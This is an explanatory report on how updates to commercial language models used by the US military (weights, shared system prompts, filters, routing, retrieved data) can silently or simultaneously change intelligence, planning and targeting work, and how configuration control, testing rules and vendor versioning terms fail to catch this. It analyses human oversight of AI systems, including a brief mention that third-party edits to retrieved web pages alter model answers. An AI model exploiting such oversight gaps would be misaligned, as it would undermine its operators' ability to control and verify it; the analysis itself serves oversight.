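# Simultaneous AI model updates across defense systems, and military configuration control

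## What a model update is and where the US military uses commercial models

The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, buys large language models from a few American companies. A large language model is a program that takes in text and responds with text. Military staff use them to summarize intelligence, draft plans, support targeting and do office work, and one company's model may be used for several of these tasks.

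A model update is any change by a vendor or an operator that alters how a deployed model behaves. AI companies revise their products many times a year, and some changes take only minutes. Armed forces use a slower process called configuration management, in which they record what a system consists of and approve, test and log every change to it. If intelligence analysts, planners and targeting staff all depend on one model, a single update can change the work of all three at once, possibly without their knowing it.

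### The layers of a model service

What a user knows as ChatGPT or Gemini is a stack of parts, and different people can change different parts.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model version is one fixed set of weights, usually identified by a name and a date. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. A service can layer several system prompts, with one from the vendor, another from an integrator (a contractor that builds the vendor's model into a military system), and sometimes more from users. The Department of War lists "custom GPTs" among the core features of ChatGPT Mil, the military edition of ChatGPT. These are chatbots that a user sets up with instructions for a particular task.

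Safety filters are separate software that screens a model's inputs and outputs and can block either. OpenAI promised safeguards at both the model and platform levels in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). A refusal can therefore come from the model's weights or from something outside them, and the user usually cannot tell which.

Routing software decides which model handles a request, for instance by sending easy questions to a small, cheap one. Grok for Government, the edition of xAI's Grok model that the military uses, has "auto, fast and expert" modes, according to Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. It is unclear from that description whether the modes use different models or run one model for longer. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that Cameron Stanley, the Department's AI chief,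 complained in September 2026 of a shortage of computing capacity and wanted models of the right size for each use. To do this, an operator could move requests to smaller models, and users would get different answers even though no vendor had released anything.

Connected data and tools are the documents, databases and search engines that a model uses. Gemini, Google's model, has drawn on retrieved documents and on Google Search since its military launch, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), from the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The CDAO has since begun to connect Gemini to GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. When a third party edits a web page that Gemini retrieves, Gemini's answer changes. This is not a model update in the strict sense, because neither the vendor nor the operator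 has changed anything.

The last component is the serving software, which loads the weights onto chips and runs requests through them. Its settings determine the numerical precision of the calculations, how much text the model can take in, and how random its word choices are. A mistake in the software or its settings can spoil the model's output even when the weights haven't changed.

The times below are typical of commercial practice and leave out any approval that a military customer may require.

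| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor; an integrator or the Department, if the vendor lets them retrain a copy | Weeks or months to train, minutes to hours to swap in | Every application that loads the new version |
| System prompt | Whoever wrote that prompt: vendor, integrator, government office or user | Minutes | Every application that shares the prompt |
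| Safety filters | Usually whoever runs the service | Minutes for a threshold, days or longer for a retrained filter | All traffic through the filter, which may serve several models |
| Routing | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | Every request of the kind that the operator redirects |
| Connected data and tools | The owner of the data; for web pages, anyone who edits them | Continuously | Every model and application that consults the source |
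| Serving software | The vendor or cloud company that hosts the model | Hours to days | Every model on the affected servers |

Customers who want to avoid unexpected changes often ask for a pinned version, a model version they keep until they choose to change it. Pinning keeps the weights the same, but it does not by itself prevent changes to the items in the other five rows.

### Three ways of supplying a model

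How much of the table a vendor controls depends on where the model runs.

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor runs the model on its own servers and customers reach it over the internet, so the vendor can change nearly every layer for everybody at once. The public uses ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude this way, and so do some officials when off duty. One told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. Sensitive military material cannot go on these public services. The Department requires a separate environment for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but below secret, a defense official explained in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

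That separate environment is a government cloud region, a walled-off set of servers that a cloud company or vendor runs under government security rules. The Department's shared AI portal, GenAI.mil, works this way. A former official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Work to bring ChatGPT Mil into the environment started in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it opened on August 31. A change to the commercial ChatGPT does not necessarily reach the military edition, because engineers keep the two separate. Within the region, though, one edit can reach every user of the military edition. The product will also keep changing after approval, since the Department announced at launch that it would add features over time.

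The remaining route is to deliver a copy of the weights and the serving software to a classified network. If that network has no internet connection, a new version arrives only when somebody carries it in and installs it. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them sell cloud computing, so some copies are probably in a cloud company's classified region, where the company's own cleared staff handle maintenance.

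James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) would go onto the secret network, the top-secret network and the still more restricted special access programs, Harper reported. Networks that are cut off from one another each need their own copy of a model, and over time those copies end up on different versions. A planner on the secret network and an analyst on the top-secret one could both be using "ChatGPT" on the same day but have different versions. This separation makes a bad update less likely to reach everyone at once, although the Department's 30-day target for bringing in new models tends to reduce the differences between copies. It also makes returning to the previous version after a faulty update slower, unless the network's operators have kept that version.

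### Which models do which work

The Maven Smart System, a platform by the software company Palantir, supports both intelligence and weapons work by combining data streams for commanders and speeding up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters in September that Palantir's work had moved off Claude "months ago". In October, Palantir's technology chief told the press that Anthropic's AI was in substance "already replaced", according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar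 says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

Michael did not explain which steps of targeting the language models perform. Maven also contains algorithms that the Department develops itself, so an update to ChatGPT would not necessarily change how Maven identifies a launcher in a photograph. It could more easily affect the text that accompanies the detection, such as the summary of reports, the comparison of options, and the draft for a commander.

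Maven is also absorbing other work. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data, according to Stanley in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and it supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). When one model supports several of Maven's functions, they can all go wrong on the same day for the same reason, which would rarely happen with ten separate systems. Who approves changes to Maven therefore matters, and the Department has become less open about that. After it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, its spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven program, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

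Office work and much unclassified planning go through the GenAI.mil portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal opened in December 2025 with only Gemini, that Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026, and that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The Department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used for combat.

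On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. A headline from the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), conflicts with his figure, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total. Mazol's figure is safer because it is in line with the Department's earlier counts of 1.3 million after five months and 1.6 million after six. Before the portal, he said, roughly 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI, on "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere.

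Those users have also built agents, small assistants that carry out a task under their creator's instructions. The Department counted hundreds of thousands of them within five months. An agent may behave differently even if its owner hasn't touched its instructions, because the model underneath has changed. An official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the kind of connection through which other software can call a model. The lack of an API limits the damage, because a faulty answer on the portal gets into another system mainly when a person copies it there.

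Having a choice of several vendors limits it too. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried that the one model might fall behind its competitors, but using several also limits shared faults, since an update to ChatGPT does not change Grok. How much protection this gives depends on which models staff habitually use. If analysts, planners and targeting staff all use the same one, having others available does not help them.

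### Silent updates and simultaneous updates

A silent update is one that a vendor or operator makes without telling users beforehand. A simultaneous update reaches several functions at the same time. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to treat them as the same because the worst case is an update that is both.

| | Reaches one function | Reaches several functions together |
|---|---|---|
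| Users know beforehand | The CDAO announces that it is connecting Gemini to GAMECHANGER, which changes how staff look up policy (real) | Google gives notice that Gemini on GenAI.mil will move to a new version on a set date, and planning, logistics and personnel offices all move that day (hypothetical) |
| Silent | An integrator rewrites the system prompt of one intelligence summarizer and does not tell the analysts (hypothetical) | An operator adds a line to a system prompt that intelligence, planning and targeting tools share, and tells nobody (hypothetical) |

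Silent updates and simultaneous updates need different remedies. Advance notice lets people test the new model, but if everyone still switches on the same day, a fault that the tests missed will reach everyone. Separate prompts, versions or update dates break up a simultaneous update but may leave each group as uninformed as before. An update can also be silent for only some of the people it affects. If a vendor notifies the integrator weeks ahead and the integrator doesn't tell the analyst, the update is still silent for the analyst.

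### A hypothetical example: the cautious prompt

In a hypothetical case, a classified network hosts one copy of a commercial model, and three applications use it: a summarizer for intelligence reports, a planning assistant, and a tool that suggests targets for staff to consider. Each application has its own instructions, but all three receive a common system prompt from the operator. An officer complains that a summary was worded too confidently. The operator adds one sensible line to the common prompt: "Where evidence is incomplete, express uncertainty and avoid recommending irreversible action."

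1. The summarizer reads the same kind of reports as the day before. Yesterday it gave 80% confidence that a group of vehicles were missile launchers. Today it gives 65%.
2. The planning assistant takes in that summary. It has also received the new line itself, so it adds caveats of its own and puts two days of extra reconnaissance ahead of the strike.
3. The targeting tool shows only candidates with a confidence of at least 70%. The vehicles fall below the cutoff and vanish from the list. Even with a lower cutoff, the model might have held them back, since a strike is about as irreversible as an action can be.
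4. A commander sees a hesitant summary, a hesitant plan and an empty target list, and concludes that three sources agree. They agree because of one sentence in a prompt.

Targeting has become more cautious because someone decided to fix a summary. No software has crashed and no alarm has gone off. The caution might even be right, if the old summaries did claim too much, but the problem is that nobody decided to make targeting more cautious.

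The change reaches the planning assistant and the targeting tool through both the shared system prompt and the summarizer's output, and each safeguard blocks only one of these paths. Separate system prompts would have confined the new line to the summarizer, but the other two applications would still have received the 65% figure. An analyst who compares the summary with the original reports can restore the figure to 80% before it is passed on, though this doesn't remove the new line from a shared prompt that the other applications already use.

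Human review of a model's suggested targets is a weaker check than it looks. A reviewer who checks every suggestion will catch a bad one but won't see a target the model left out. To notice the omission, someone would have to compare the list with the raw reports, or run earlier cases through the updated model and see which targets it no longer suggests.

Suppose somebody notices a week later and the operator deletes the line. New requests return to normal within minutes, but that week's summaries stay in the files, at 65%, and the planning assistant keeps reading them.

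## Military rules for changing a fielded system

In the hypothetical case of the cautious prompt, an operator needed nobody's permission to add a line that altered targeting. An engineer who wants to move a connector on a missile has to submit a proposal, wait for a board's decision and let testers check the result. The armed forces use configuration management to guard against silent updates, and staged fielding, in which a few units receive a change before the rest, to guard against simultaneous ones. Both practices were developed around hardware, and neither fits a language model well.

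### How configuration management works

The Department of Defense developed configuration management in the 1950s, chiefly for missiles and aircraft. A missile contains thousands of parts from many contractors, and crews may maintain it for decades. If a supplier moves a connector without telling anyone, spare parts may stop fitting. Missiles built a month after a flight test may also differ from the one that passed, and when one fails, investigators can't tell which design was at fault. The department's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001) lists benefits that address these problems: factories can repeat what they have built, staff can judge a change's effects before approving it, and repair crews don't have to work by trial and error.

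The next full edition of the Department of Defense's handbook, *Configuration Management Guidance* (MIL-HDBK-61B), came out in April 2020. It covers both purchase and maintenance, but it is "for guidance only and cannot be cited as a requirement". An undated catalog entry lists MIL-HDBK-61B(1) as the most recent version, with the same disclaimer.

Configuration rules bind an AI vendor only if its contract includes them. The engineering society SAE publishes an industry standard, *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), known as EIA-649C. It describes how a buyer can demand a configuration plan from a supplier, review it and make it part of the contract. A companion document, SAE's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, contains hardware and software requirements that a military buyer can adapt and insert into a contract.

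Configuration control starts with a baseline, the approved description of a system against which people judge changes. The Air Force's *Change Control* distinguishes three baselines. The functional baseline states what the whole system must do, the allocated baseline assigns those functions to its parts, and the product baseline describes exactly how to build it. For a missile, the functional baseline might require a range of 100 kilometers, the allocated baseline might require a certain thrust from the motor, and the product baseline would include the motor's drawings.

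Anyone who wants to depart from a baseline submits an engineering change proposal to a configuration control board. The 2015 article *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* reports that a working group updated the Department of Defense's form for these proposals, DD Form 1692, to go with the SAE requirements of the same title. In the Department's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A* (2001), the board consists of technical and administrative representatives who recommend approval or disapproval, and a written directive records the outcome.

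The scrutiny a proposal gets depends on its class. A major change (Class I in older documents) affects something the customer has approved, such as performance, safety or the way parts connect. A minor change (Class II), such as correcting a typing error on a drawing, does not, and the contractor can usually make it without going to the customer's board. The boundary has caused problems even for hardware. The Department had to write *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* because the 2015 edition of the defense standard used the terms without a contractually enforceable definition of "major".

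After a change is approved, configuration managers track where it has been applied, which they call status accounting. For example, a change might apply from the fortieth aircraft onward, with the first 39 receiving it at their next overhaul, and the records then show which aircraft has which version. The versions don't all have to match. SAE notes that approved configurations of one product can be in production, in use and on their way to disposal at the same time. Audits then check the records against the product itself. One kind of audit checks whether the product performs as its documents require, and another checks whether its parts match the documents.

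If followed, these rules would rule out a silent update, at least for the people who run a system. But the customer does not control every change. In its guidance, the Department of Defense acknowledges that "a major share of configuration control authority" has moved to contractors, although the Department must still make sure that equipment and software work together. This division of labor is sensible when a contractor changes the inside of a pump without changing its output. It works less well for a language model, because a vendor's internal change can alter the wording and judgments that other systems take in.

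### Staged fielding

The armed forces also test a new system in steps. During developmental testing, the contractor and the program office check whether it meets its specification. During operational testing, a separate test agency gives it to ordinary troops in realistic conditions, which can reveal faults that the specification's writers didn't foresee. The service then fields the system to a few units, and to the rest once those units have used it for a while. For major weapon programs, federal law requires operational testing before the program goes beyond low-rate production. That law does little to slow updates to a chatbot on an office portal, because the chatbot is not a major weapon program.

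The order matters because each step exposes more people to any faults the earlier steps missed. If a new version of an aircraft's software freezes in heavy rain, a squadron that discovers this can ground its aircraft while the others fly on the old version.

A language model is harder to update in stages. In the example of the cautious prompt, three applications shared one copy of a model. To move only the summarizer to a new version, the operator would have to run both versions side by side, which takes roughly twice the memory, and the Department's AI chief has already complained of a shortage of computing capacity. Updating one unit at a time doesn't fully contain the new version, because if a headquarters tries it and sends summaries to a unit that still has the old one, the new model's judgments still reach that unit's planning assistant. Withdrawing summaries that people have already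 read is also harder than grounding aircraft.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the best-known rule on software changes in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

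After such a weapon's initial operational test, the military must also test later changes, under instructions from the Department's director of operational test and evaluation. These tests are meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers use automated tools where feasible and look for new "operating states", meaning the system's status at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or firing. A new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

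Those instructions suit a radar-guided gun, which has a short list of operating states, but nobody has such a list for a language model. If an update makes the model hedge more often when reports conflict, the directive's definition would let a tester call that either a new operating state or no change at all.

Autonomous weapons outside certain defensive and non-lethal categories also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive has no measure of "substantially". New weights could count as a substantial difference, since nearly every number in the model may have changed. But a program office could argue that the algorithm is the same because the architecture, mission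 and targets haven't changed.

That argument probably doesn't arise for most military uses of commercial models. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approval. It classes a weapon that cues and prioritizes targets for an operator as semi-autonomous, which sounds much like what Maven does. But Maven also handles logistics and budgets, so an official could reasonably class it as a planning tool, and then an update to its language model would not trigger a test under the directive.

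*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The rule would need a limit, because radio report summaries, weather forecasts and fuel spreadsheets all contribute to strikes, and covering all the tools that produce them would delay many harmless fixes. A more practical rule would cover any model whose output can add a target to a list or keep one off it.

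Even within its scope, the directive is better suited to some faults than others. In the cautious-prompt example, no safety feature degraded when the vehicles disappeared from the target list, so the system would have passed a test of safety features alone. The directive's glossary defines failure more broadly, as a loss of intended functionality, and states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A tester who followed the glossary would also look for excessive caution.

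Commanders also have a duty to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. They can't do that without knowing whether the model has changed since the test, so an unannounced update could put them in breach of the rule even if they do nothing differently.

The directive may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) gave the Department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which recommended tightening the definitions. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Department's public website still carries the 2023 text, and the press does not seem to have reported a replacement.

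### The test manual for AI systems

A more detailed set of rules appeared in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) deals with operational testing of systems that contain AI, and unlike the directive it mentions model updates outright:

- Testers help to evaluate whether a system's performance in the field has changed, including because of "intentional model updates" or gradual drift.
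- The program manager decides in advance what will trigger new operational testing after fielding.
- Test plans explain when and how developers retrain a model, which regression tests are needed, and how the program tracks versions of data and models. (A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to find anything that has got worse.)
- Testers hold back a set of test cases that the developers never see.
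- They support ways to go back to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if the system starts to perform badly.

This is close to what a careful customer would want for ChatGPT or Gemini, but the manual's opening paragraphs exclude generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it "mature".

The exclusion is understandable because the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. An image classifier either recognizes the launcher in a photograph or it doesn't, so testers can count its mistakes. Summaries are harder to score, since two accurate summaries of the same reports can leave a commander with different impressions. The Pentagon's research office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods and tools for assessing AI "are still emerging".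 The result is still odd, because within Maven the manual can apply to the algorithm that spots the launcher but not to the model that tells a commander how seriously to take it.

Extending the manual to commercial models would take more than deleting a line, because testers are supposed to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's configuration records, training data and trained parameters. A contractor that builds a classifier for the Army might agree to that, but a company whose parameters are its most valuable secret has much less reason to, especially if the military is only one of its customers.

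The Department has since published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), in February 2025. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported a new manual on cyber testing this March. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no revision of the AI test manual in 2026, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the log leaves out the original manual too. The president's June memorandum also gave the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. That deadline fell on October 3. The methods could fill the gap for language models, but the memorandum allows for classified versions, so the public may never see them all.

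### How software had already escaped the older sequence

Reformers inside the Pentagon had been criticizing the step-by-step sequence for years before ChatGPT, so the contrast between a fast AI industry and a slow military is partly out of date.

In a list of dos and don'ts for software, the Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers, told the Pentagon to stop managing software like hardware. It suggested shipping a 70% solution within months and improving it every few weeks, rather than spending two years on detailed requirements. It also recommended running automated tests throughout development, so that a program could release new code continuously instead of waiting for operational testers to certify a finished product.

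The Department adopted much of this advice in its software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules from 2020. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, programs on the pathway must release new capability at least once a year and can issue security fixes between releases. The rules allow more frequent releases, even weekly ones.

Security approval changed as well. Before a system can run on a military network, an official has to accept its security risks and sign an authorization to operate. Getting a first authorization takes between six months and three years, FedTech (2025) reports, and the delay can add more than $1.5 million to the cost of a system. If every significant change might reopen that process, programs will put off changes, including ones that would make the system safer. The Department has therefore been moving toward continuous authorization,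 as GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Revamps Tech Strategies to Advance DevSecOps* describes. Officials approve a team's way of building and monitoring software, and later releases can go out under that approval as long as the team keeps to it. (Separate rules for government clouds govern what a hosting company may change.)

Continuous authorization depends on automated tests that people trust. This is reasonable for ordinary software. A function that converts map coordinates has one right answer for each input, and a computer can check a million of them overnight. A language model may phrase its answer differently each time, and a good answer to a planning question has no single correct form. Automated scoring is still possible, often with a second model as the judge, but a passing score then shows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one on the questions tested. The looser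 rules replaced some human approval with better automated checks, but a program that uses a language model can drop the approval before those checks exist.

The newest software rules deal with part of this. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on September 8. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a human must approve AI-generated changes to code that is critical for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. This is a form of status accounting, but it covers AI only as a programming tool. An investigator could use the records to find which model wrote a line of Maven's code, but not which model summarized a given day's reports. A broader provision, closer to the problem, requires the Department's components to verify before deployment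 that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are good enough, and to keep monitoring those benchmarks while it is in use.

### The 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Department's leaders an AI strategy memorandum that goes much further. In it, he directs the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach military users "within 30 days of public release" and makes this speed a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy (Department of War, 2026). Because the 30 days begin at public release, the military's update schedule depends on when vendors release their models. If three vendors each released a model every two months, the Department would have to absorb 18 replacements a year on every network that carries all three vendors' models.

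Hegseth also wants "rapid model updates across all echelons", meaning at every level of command. The deadline encourages simultaneous updates, although he never asks for them in the memorandum. A program could update in stages within the month, but switching everyone on the same day is the easiest way to meet the deadline.

There are serious reasons to update quickly. Hegseth's main reason is competition; he describes military AI as a race and argues that troops should not be using models that are "months or years old". A cautious tester should accept other reasons too. Old models also make mistakes, and a mistake that a newer version would have avoided does as much harm as one that an update introduces. Slow approval also delays repairs. If removing the line from the cautious prompt had required a month of review, the summaries would have been wrong for a month. Teams that update often get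 practice at it and have fewer changes to search through when something breaks. The memorandum similarly calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". Field use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, which is also why the armed forces run operational tests.

The memorandum does not distinguish between uses. Hegseth asks the Department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people want. That is easy to believe for a portal where clerks draft letters, but the same 30 days apply to the strategy's project to build AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A new model that is better on average may be worse at one task, and when the output is a target list, that task could matter more than the average.

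The strategy also rewards speed more than care. For the showcase projects, the CDAO must report each month on how quickly they deploy and complete a cycle of work, and it must measure how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Nobody has to report how often an update made something worse or how long a rollback took. On the monthly report, a project leader would look bad for delaying a release by a week to run more tests, but might not look bad for shipping a faulty update until its effect on a mission became obvious.

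The memorandum covers testing under the heading of a wartime approach to "blockers", but the wording is clumsy. Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He more likely means that testing is itself a blocker, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That reading supports doing fewer tests. Read literally, the phrase could also mean removing whatever gets in the way of testing, which would support buying automated test equipment.

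The memorandum also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute, which includes most of the rules described above. The test manual and the directive on autonomous weapons are the Department's own issuances, although parts of them carry out laws. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can grant a waiver for urgent military need, and that waiver covers the senior approvals but not the testing. On paper, the new board could waive the testing too.

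Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, but it also directs them to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is the closest these documents come to banning silent updates. The memorandum defines other terms but not "materially", so a vendor could decide that a small change to a safety filter doesn't count. "The government" can also mean one contracting office, whose approval doesn't ensure that the analysts hear of the update.

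Military programs may also fail to follow the rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Department's own AI guidelines. The projects reviewed included target recognition. If programs already struggle to follow general AI guidelines, a monthly deadline is unlikely to help.

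### A model replacement as a change proposal

If the Department kept the 30-day target and also insisted on proper configuration management, someone would have to write a change proposal for each new model. According to Systems and Proposal Engineering Company (2024), such a proposal identifies the change, establishes its impact and documents the steps to carry it out. Establishing the impact is the difficult part when the change is a new language model.

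In a hypothetical case, the operator of the classified network from the earlier example wants to replace the model that the three applications share. The current version dates from March 3. The vendor released its successor to the public on September 14, and the operator writes the proposal on September 26, 18 days before the deadline. The headings below are a simplified version of those in a typical change proposal.

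| Field | Entry | Can the operator fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Item to change | Language model, version of March 3 | Yes |
| Replacement | Version of September 14, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Yes, if the vendor delivers the weights as a file; a hosted service may give only a name |
| Reason | Newer version available; 30-day target | Yes |
| Description of the change | New weights throughout | Only in form: a list of billions of altered numbers tells a reviewer nothing |
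| Baseline affected | Product baseline: new file. Functional baseline: unknown | Half of it |
| Class | Major or minor | Not from the documents |
| Effect on performance | Vendor's benchmark scores; effect on this network's work unknown | Not without local tests |
| Effect on connected systems | Same file formats and text limits; effect of new wording or confidence figures unknown | Only the technical part |
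| Effect on safety | Unknown | No |
| Where and when to install | Secret network, October 10, all three applications | Yes, if the operator has a list of everything that uses the model |
| Tests | Rerun 200 past cases in each application | Yes, but nobody can say how much of the model's behavior they cover |
| Rollback | Keep the March version and its prompts for 90 days | Yes, though summaries written in the meantime stay in the files |
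| Cost and schedule | Staff hours, computing time, dates | Yes |

The form shows who is changing what, where and when. With it, the planners and targeting staff in the cautious-prompt case would have seen the proposal before the change. The three applications might also not have changed simultaneously, if someone on the board had noticed that they shared a date and asked for separate ones.

The remaining empty entries all depend on a specification that doesn't exist. When engineers propose a new motor for a missile, the board can compare its thrust with the thrust required of the old one. No document specifies how often a language model should express doubt, which report it should give more weight when two conflict, or what it should leave out of a summary. The weights determine all of this, and the operator has an exact record of them, but nobody can work out the behavior by reading them.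 The operator can therefore prove which model is installed without being able to say what it was approved to do.

The most dangerous gap is in the row on connected systems. The targeting tool's 70% cutoff made sense only because the old model tended to give a certain kind of case about 80%. That 80% was in effect part of the interface between the two systems, but nobody had documented it. If a new version gives the same case 65%, it still fits every documented interface, but the case falls below the cutoff and the target list ends up empty.

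The class of the change is unclear for the same reason. A major change affects approved requirements, and since none of these mentions the model's behavior, an operator in a hurry could call the replacement minor. It is even more tempting to call a system prompt change minor. On a change form, the sentence that caused the trouble in the cautious-prompt case would look like a correction to a manual, with one line added, no new parts, no cost, and an old version that anyone can restore in a minute. Reviewers can often roughly judge the risk of a hardware change by its size, but this doesn't work for prompts.

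The board could build a substitute for the missing specification out of examples. It could take several hundred old intelligence reports, have experienced analysts write down an acceptable range of confidence for each, and approve those ranges as part of the functional baseline. A new version that gave 65% where the analysts accepted 75 to 85% would then fail before anyone used it, and the board would have a specific figure to debate. The test manual's held-back test cases apply much the same idea to classifiers. Most of the work comes at the start, since the operator can rerun the cases for every later model in an afternoon. But someone has to choose the cases, and the operator who added the cautious line was thinking about summaries and probably would not have thought to include a target list.

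## Vendor terms and government cloud rules for changing a model

Even with good test cases, a configuration board needs the vendor to allow time to run them before withdrawing the old version, and to keep the version that passed unchanged. Vendors' published terms partly meet both needs. Federal rules add little, because most of them deal with security and barely cover how a model behaves.

### Fixed names and moving names

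Software that calls a commercial model sends the model's name with each request. Some names always point to the same version, and others point to the newest one. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a name of the second kind, chat-latest, which points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on May 28, 2026, and had updated it three times by October 7. The company recommends other models for production use. A program built on chat-latest could have changed its behavior three times in under five months without the customer changing anything.

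Fixed and moving model names are easy to confuse. Older Claude models had a fixed name that ended in a date and a shorter, undated name that moved between versions. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the undated names have been fixed too, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Google Cloud lists "gemini-2.5-pro" both as a fixed version and as an alias that moves to the newest stable release, so an auditor who finds that name in a program's code can't tell from it whether the program has pinned its model.

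A pinned version lasts only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialized ones, and as little as two weeks for previews. It gave users of GPT-5 exactly six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from October 14 to January 14. OpenAI says it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives no reason for these two in its list of retirements. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that users of Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly that. Anthropic also does not expect to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, and it sets such a date for each of its current models.

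These dates mainly matter when a program's managers want to keep its current model, as they might with a targeting tool whose testers needed four months to approve that model. A program that meets the Department's 30-day target will have switched to a newer model long before these dates.

### What can change under a pinned version

Anthropic says that it never changes the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name, but that it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's list of likely ones. It warns that these updates occasionally cause small differences in behavior, and tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Customers are therefore expected to discover some changes by their effects.

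A larger case came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd. Three days later, it reported that it had fixed a bug in how the software encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. The models' names stayed the same, and the changelog has no earlier warning of the fix, so anyone relying on that page had no advance notice. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. If an operator had tested a tool for reading aerial photographs on September 23, the results would have been out of date by September 25.

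Vendors have also been withdrawing some of the settings and tools used for testing. Testers often set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero to make answers easier to repeat. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from its newest interface in October. Testers now have to run each case several times and compare the spread of answers. On November 30, OpenAI was due to close its platform for building and running evaluations, so customers who kept their regression tests there had to move them.

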